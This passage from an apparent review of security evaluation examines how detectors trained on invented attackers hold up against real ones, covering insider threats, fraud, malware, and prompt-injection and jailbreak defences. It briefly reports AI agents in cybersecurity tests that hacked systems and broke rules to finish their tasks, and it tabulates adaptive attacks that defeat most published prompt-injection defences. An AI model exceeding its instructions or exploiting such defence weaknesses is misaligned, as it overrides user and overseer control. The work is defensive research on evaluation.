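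Both incidents arose in cybersecurity tests rather than ordinary use, as did the other cases that Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes. The agents' task was to break into something, and the testers had switched off filters that normally block such behaviour in released models. The share of runs that went wrong is therefore a poor guide to how often an office assistant would exceed its instructions. The tests also gave agents few occasions to promote themselves or flatter a user, so the absence of those motives is not evidence that they are unrealistic.

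Researchers could imitate the incidents without inventing a motive by giving agents impossible tasks in a sealed environment and recording what they do. The agents' aims would then come from the models themselves, although the researchers would still choose the circumstances.

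## What the cases share and where they differ

In nearly all eight cases, researchers or contest organisers chose the attacker's goals. The real data available for checking them varied much more.

| Case | Who chose the goals | How the behaviour was generated | Real data used as a check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest employees | Researchers, some with counter-intelligence experts | Scripts, students in a game, language models in office roles | None from known insiders | Performance on real insiders unknown |
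| Electricity theft | Researchers | Six formulas applied to honest readings | Confirmed thieves, but only mixed with invented ones | Performance of formula-trained detectors on real thieves unknown |
| Money laundering | Researchers | A generator trained against a detector | 5,000 bank accounts, 184 of them labelled suspicious | 18.5% of suspicious accounts found, against 13.6% for existing rules |
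| Malicious commands and malware | Experts picked a technique or malware family | Templates and language models | Verified incidents at Google, real Android malware | F1 of up to 0.95 for reverse shells, detection rates of 6% to 72% for Android families |
| Prompt injection benchmarks | Benchmark makers and GPT-4 | Instructions placed in documents and tool outputs | None, only other benchmarks | One detector found 95% of attacks on one benchmark and 2% on another |
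| Prompt injection on the public web | Benchmark makers, compared with authors of real pages | Benchmark instructions, contest emails | 15,387 injections from the web | Benchmarks covered most harmful goals but missed the conflict over scraping |
| Malicious chatbot users | Researchers and Anthropic | Language models and paid testers | Real harmless conversations, no known offenders | One detector's false-positive rate rose from 9% to 91% with real users |
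| AI agents with unauthorised aims | Researchers | Instructions to a model, or training | Two incidents in July 2026, compared by motive | Real agents broke rules mainly to finish their assigned task |

Only the studies of money laundering and of malicious commands and malware trained a detector entirely on invented attackers and then measured how many real ones it found. In the other six cases, the real data consisted of harmless activity, described what attackers wanted, or did not exist in a usable form.

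Researchers sometimes overlook this gap because they mistake synthetic data for real data. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) uses release 4.2 of the CERT data to test whether its detector works beyond its own simulation, and calls CERT "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset". But the CERT data are also simulated, so the test compares one simulation with another. By contrast, *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) states that the CERT data are synthetic and that the five insiders in release 6.2 cannot support broad claims.

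### Four ways an invented attacker can mislead

A test can omit a goal that real attackers have. For example, the CERT scenarios contain no fraud, and the tests of AI agents included no agent that attacked an outside company to pass a test it had been assigned. Inspecting the data will not reveal the omission, because every attack in the dataset may be realistic. Researchers can find it only through outside sources, such as court records or incident reports.

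An attacker with the right goal can still behave unrealistically. Flynt points out that CERT's insiders never trick a colleague or gather files in several stages. The dataset is also fixed, so researchers cannot generate new cases from it. Unrealistic behaviour can make detection either too easy or too hard. Scripted insiders who work odd hours are easy to notice, but the automated jailbreaks, with their formal, neutral messages, were harder to detect than the ones people wrote. Because the error can go in either direction, a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a safety margin from the score.

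Artefacts are a separate problem because they can appear even when the goal and the behaviour are right. They can also appear in data that contain no synthetic attacks. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. When they replaced the Chinese malware with malware from Google Play, one detector's detection rate fell from 96% to 85% and another's from 88% to 73%. The address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detectors had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

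Invented attackers usually stay the same once written. A real attacker who fails can try something else, so a dataset that was realistic when the detector entered service may soon be out of date.

More realistic data can correct unrealistic behaviour and remove artefacts, but they cannot supply a goal that nobody thought of or the next move of an attacker who has studied the detector. These gaps limit what researchers can learn from expert ratings and statistical comparisons, which assess only the attacks already in the dataset.

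### How the mix of goals determines the score

Even with realistic attacks, the overall detection rate depends on how many attacks pursue each goal:

D = Σ p_g × d_g

Here p_g is the share of attacks with goal g, and d_g is the detection rate for that goal. In Liu's tests, the detector Sheltron found 88% of the injections aimed at a specific harmful outcome, such as a scam, and 16% of those containing code that alters the user's system. If 90% of attacks are of the first type and 10% are of the second, the overall rate is 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 16%, or 81%. With the proportions reversed, the overall rate falls to 23%, although the detector and the individual attacks are the same.

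Whatever the mix, the overall rate cannot fall below the lowest rate for any single goal. That makes the lowest rate a useful figure for a developer who does not know what attackers will want. But it is a floor only for the goals in the test. If a share q of real attacks have a goal that the test omitted, the overall rate becomes

(1 − q) × D + q × d_missing

and d_missing could be anything from 0 to 100%. With D at 81% and q at 30%, the real detection rate could lie anywhere between 57% and 87%.

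Attackers can also change the mix of attacks. A criminal who wants money may not care whether it comes from a scam or from tampering with a computer, and will move to whichever the detector misses more often. A future detection rate estimated from each type's share of past attacks would then be too high, even if those shares were accurate at the time.

### What theory can guarantee

Learning theory puts a limit on how much worse a detector can do when it moves from one source of data to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

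ε_T ≤ ε_S + ½d + λ

Here, ε_S is the detector's error rate on the invented data and ε_T is its error rate on the real data. The divergence d measures how different the two datasets are, as far as detectors of the chosen type can distinguish them. Any two such detectors disagree on some fraction of the invented data and some fraction of the real data, and d is twice the largest gap between those fractions across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that a single detector of that type could achieve.

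Suppose the error on invented data is 2%, d is 0.3 and λ is 3%. The error on real data is then at most 2% + 15% + 3% = 20%. If λ is large, no detector of that type can do well on both datasets. This would happen if the same kind of request were labeled an attack in one dataset but not in the other, as requests for a book recommendation are in the prompt injection benchmarks.

Researchers can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to tell examples from the two sources apart. If the best classifier of a suitable type can only guess, d is near zero. If it separates the sources perfectly, d reaches its maximum of 2, and the bound allows an error of 100%. This step needs no labels, so when a spam filter moves to a new user, an example Ben-David and colleagues give, that user's unsorted mail is enough.

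A security team also has plenty of unsorted records, but they may contain very few attacks or none. If one record in 10,000 is malicious, a detector that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 0.01%. So a detector can miss every attack and still meet a low upper bound on overall error.

The team could instead apply the bound to attacks alone. The term λ then disappears, because a detector that flags everything makes no errors on attacks. But estimating d now requires a sample of real attacks, which the team lacks. Without one, d could be as high as 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the detection rate.

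Even a fair number of real attacks would not be enough. When researchers estimate d from samples, the bound gains another term:

4 × √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of examples from each source, v measures the complexity of the detector type, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For a simple linear detector with nine features, v is 10. With 1,000 invented and 1,000 real attacks and a 5% chance of failure, the term is about 1.6, which is larger than any possible error rate. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 450,000 real attacks.

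The bound describes the worst case, so a useless bound does not mean that a detector will fail. Google's reverse-shell detector worked well on real incidents without any such guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues also show what a team gains from mixing real and invented examples in training. If real errors receive a weight of α and invented errors 1 − α, the weighted error differs from the real one by at most

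(1 − α) × (½d + λ)

Giving real examples more weight reduces any harm from unrealistic synthetic ones. But if there are only a few real attacks, the detector may learn their peculiarities, so the best weight depends on how many real attacks there are and how much the synthetic ones differ from them.

### Attackers who adapt

The theorem compares two fixed sources of data, but an adaptive attacker changes the real one in response to the detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, for example, the rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for Meta SecAlign. The table gives the rates after the attackers adapted to each defence.

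| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model does not obey it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
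| Protect AI | Separate detector | Above 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Separate detector | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Relies on a secret test | Succeeded in every case |
| MELON | Relies on a secret test | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Meta SecAlign's results depended heavily on the choice of test attacker. The model followed 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, 32% of those selected from Microsoft's email contest and 96% of those adapted to the model. Missing attacker goals do not explain the rise from 2% to 96%, because both tests used AgentDojo. PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other detectors, but this may be partly because, as Liu found, it raises so many false alarms.

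The rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original evaluation and chose the attack they expected to work best against it. They also assumed that attackers had ample computing power. Attacks on the detectors used the detector's own score as feedback, which is plausible for detectors that anyone can download but less so for a company's private system.

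Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of defences and tasks, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time. A defence can therefore withstand an automated attack and still fail against human attackers. The result doesn't show that a typical person would do better than the program, because it combines the efforts of many people.

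Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, and most of the injections that Google found on the public web were unsophisticated. A low detection rate against adaptive attacks therefore poorly predicts how many current attacks would get through, but it is a good reason not to rely on a detector to protect something valuable.

### Common flaws in published tests

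Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and identified ten common pitfalls in the use of machine learning. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and identified nine pitfalls. The table groups both lists by kind of problem.

| Problem | Arp and colleagues | Evertz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable data | Sampling bias | Poisoned web data, training on text written by models |
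| Wrong labels | Inaccurate labels | Unchecked labels from language models |
| Test data influence the detector | Data snooping, settings chosen on test data | Leaked test data |
| Artefacts | Spurious correlations | Spurious correlations |
| Misleading scores | Weak comparisons, unsuitable measures, ignored base rate | None |
| Test differs from use | Laboratory-only tests, unsuitable threat model | Cut-off inputs, untested changes of prompt, results for one model applied to others, unspecified model version |

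Every paper that Arp and colleagues reviewed had at least three of the pitfalls they looked for. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and data snooping 73%. In the later review, every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances. Ten papers trained a model on text written by other models, and none of them mentioned the risk of losing variety or inheriting errors.

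Evertz and colleagues also measured how some pitfalls affect results. Including 20% of the test data in training raised F1 scores by about 0.08 to 0.11. One version of GPT-4 found 82% of the hateful posts in a test, and another version found 41% in the same test. Researchers who use a language model to play an attacker or judge an attack could face similar variation, so they need to record the exact model version.

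Neither list has a separate entry for missing attacker goals. These would fall under sampling bias, since the "unsuitable threat model" of Arp and colleagues concerns attacks on the detector itself. A reviewer could therefore work through both lists and never ask whether a dataset of dishonest employees includes fraud.

*Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how thoroughly researchers had tested defences that use generative adversarial networks, the method behind the synthetic launderers. Of the 289 publications it covered, 146 stopped at offline tests, 131 of them with a single dataset and 15 with stronger controls, such as more datasets or repeated runs. Another 108 included a harder test, for instance on data from a later period or another source, and 35 used a test installation or measured practical costs. None showed sustained use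 in a working organisation.

Missing goals are especially hard to notice in this literature because 179 of the 200 publications on detection specified no particular threat or shortage of data. The review is also incomplete, because Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues could not obtain 410 of the 718 reports they sought, and companies may use such defences without publishing the results. Google's and Anthropic's detectors are used in practice, but the review does not cover them because they rely on other methods.

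### Why failing counts for more than passing

If an invented attacker gets past a detector and a real person could do the same, the detector has a weakness. One example is enough to show this, whether or not a criminal has ever tried it. If the detector catches the invented attacker, other attackers may still get through. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

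A detector's failure against a simulated attacker counts only if that attacker is feasible. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) concludes that few studies of attacks on network intrusion detectors assume realistic conditions. Some give the attacker complete knowledge of the detector, although it is among the best-protected systems on a network. Others let the attacker make unlimited attempts undetected. Apruzzese and colleagues warn that such studies may lead defenders to waste effort on unrealistic problems or wrongly conclude that all detectors based on machine learning are unreliable.

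A simulated attack must also achieve the attacker's goal. If a simulated electricity thief reverses the day's readings and escapes detection but gets a higher bill, the attack has not exposed a weakness. The same is true if a simulated launderer escapes detection but the redirected payment goes to a stranger.

Large test sets can make a pass look more convincing than it is. The reverse-shell tests by Trizna and colleagues contained more than 200,000 attacks built from only 11 templates, so a detector that caught every attack would have passed at most 11 independent tests. Even if the templates were a random sample of those that real attackers use, that result would be statistically compatible with missing 24% of real attackers' templates. The true uncertainty is larger because researchers choose their templates rather than sampling them at random.

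This argument still seems to hold even though some detectors found real attackers, because developers learned that those detectors worked by testing them on real incidents and accounts. High scores on synthetic attackers had not been a reliable guide. Most of the laundering detectors caught every synthetic launderer, but the one tested on real accounts found fewer than a fifth of the suspicious ones.

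The reverse-shell results justify a limited exception. Real and invented reverse shells need the same basic parts, so passing the test supports a conclusion about other attackers who also need those parts, but not about attackers who use another method.

A defense's failure against a simulated attack does not show how many real attackers will exploit the weakness. The detector GradSafe, for example, was weak against automated gradual jailbreaks but did much better on jailbreaks that people had written.

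### Checks for a test with invented attackers

Researchers can estimate how a detector would handle an unforeseen goal by training it on every goal except one, testing it on the one they left out, and repeating this for each goal. The lowest result is more informative than the average, which can hide a complete failure on one goal. They can then train the deployed version on all the goals.

A test is much easier for a detector to pass when only the wording of the attacks is new. When Liu tried five more attack templates on AgentDojo, the detector Prismor caught 79% of the injections, slightly more than the 72% it caught with the first three. It caught only 15% on τ-bench, where other people had written the attacks and the tool outputs had a different format. Hopkins and colleagues found a similar weakness in lie detectors when they held out whole kinds of lie.

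A separate team should invent the test attackers. Its members need to know what the system does and what an attacker could gain from it, but they should not see the training attacks. PIGuard scored 95% on BIPIA, but the people who wrote those test attacks had also written some of its training attacks. If both teams use the same language model, their attackers may share patterns from that model, so the second team should use another model or write some attacks by hand.

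The second team should also be able to revise attacks that fail, within the limits a real attacker would face. Researchers can then report how many attempts the team needed. That number differed more than fivefold between two detectors in Microsoft's email contest. A detector that takes longer to beat gives a company more time to notice repeated alarms and suspend the account.

Results should include a detection rate for each goal and the number of independent attacks behind it. A detector that finds 18 of 20 attacks has a detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Variants of one template should not count as separate attacks. With a rate for each goal, a developer can put local estimates of the shares into the formula and give more weight to the goals that would do the most damage.

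Real harmless data are needed to set the alarm threshold, as GradSafe's false alarms on real users show. But combining real harmless records with invented attacks can create artefacts, because the two come from different sources. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (2026), a study of hidden traffic between malware and its operators, avoided this by taking both harmless and malicious traffic from the same recordings of infected test machines. Its harmless traffic therefore differed from an ordinary company's.

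Researchers can deal with this conflict by using two test sets. Real harmless activity gives the false-positive rate. Matched pairs like Liu's, in which the same record appears with and without an attack, show whether the detector responds to the attack itself.

A simple calculation can reveal some artefacts before training. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) scores each feature by how well it predicts the label on its own:

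L* = (L − p_maj) / (1 − p_maj)

L is the share of records that a rule using only this feature would label correctly, and p_maj is the share of records in the larger class. Suppose 90 of 100 records are harmless and 10 are attacks. If half of the attacks contain a certain port number and no harmless record does, the rule labels 95 records correctly, and L* is (0.95 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.5. An L* near 1 needs an explanation.

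The feature may be a genuine part of the attack, so researchers should not remove it automatically. A column of unique record numbers would also score 1, because the rule could match each number to its label. The calculation misses artefacts that depend on a combination of features. Mahoney and Chan's single-byte detector was an early check of this kind.

If a team has a few confirmed attacks, it should keep some of them for a final test. A detector that catches ten out of ten independent cases could still miss up to 26% of similar attacks, and perhaps a larger share of the attacks that nobody has noticed.
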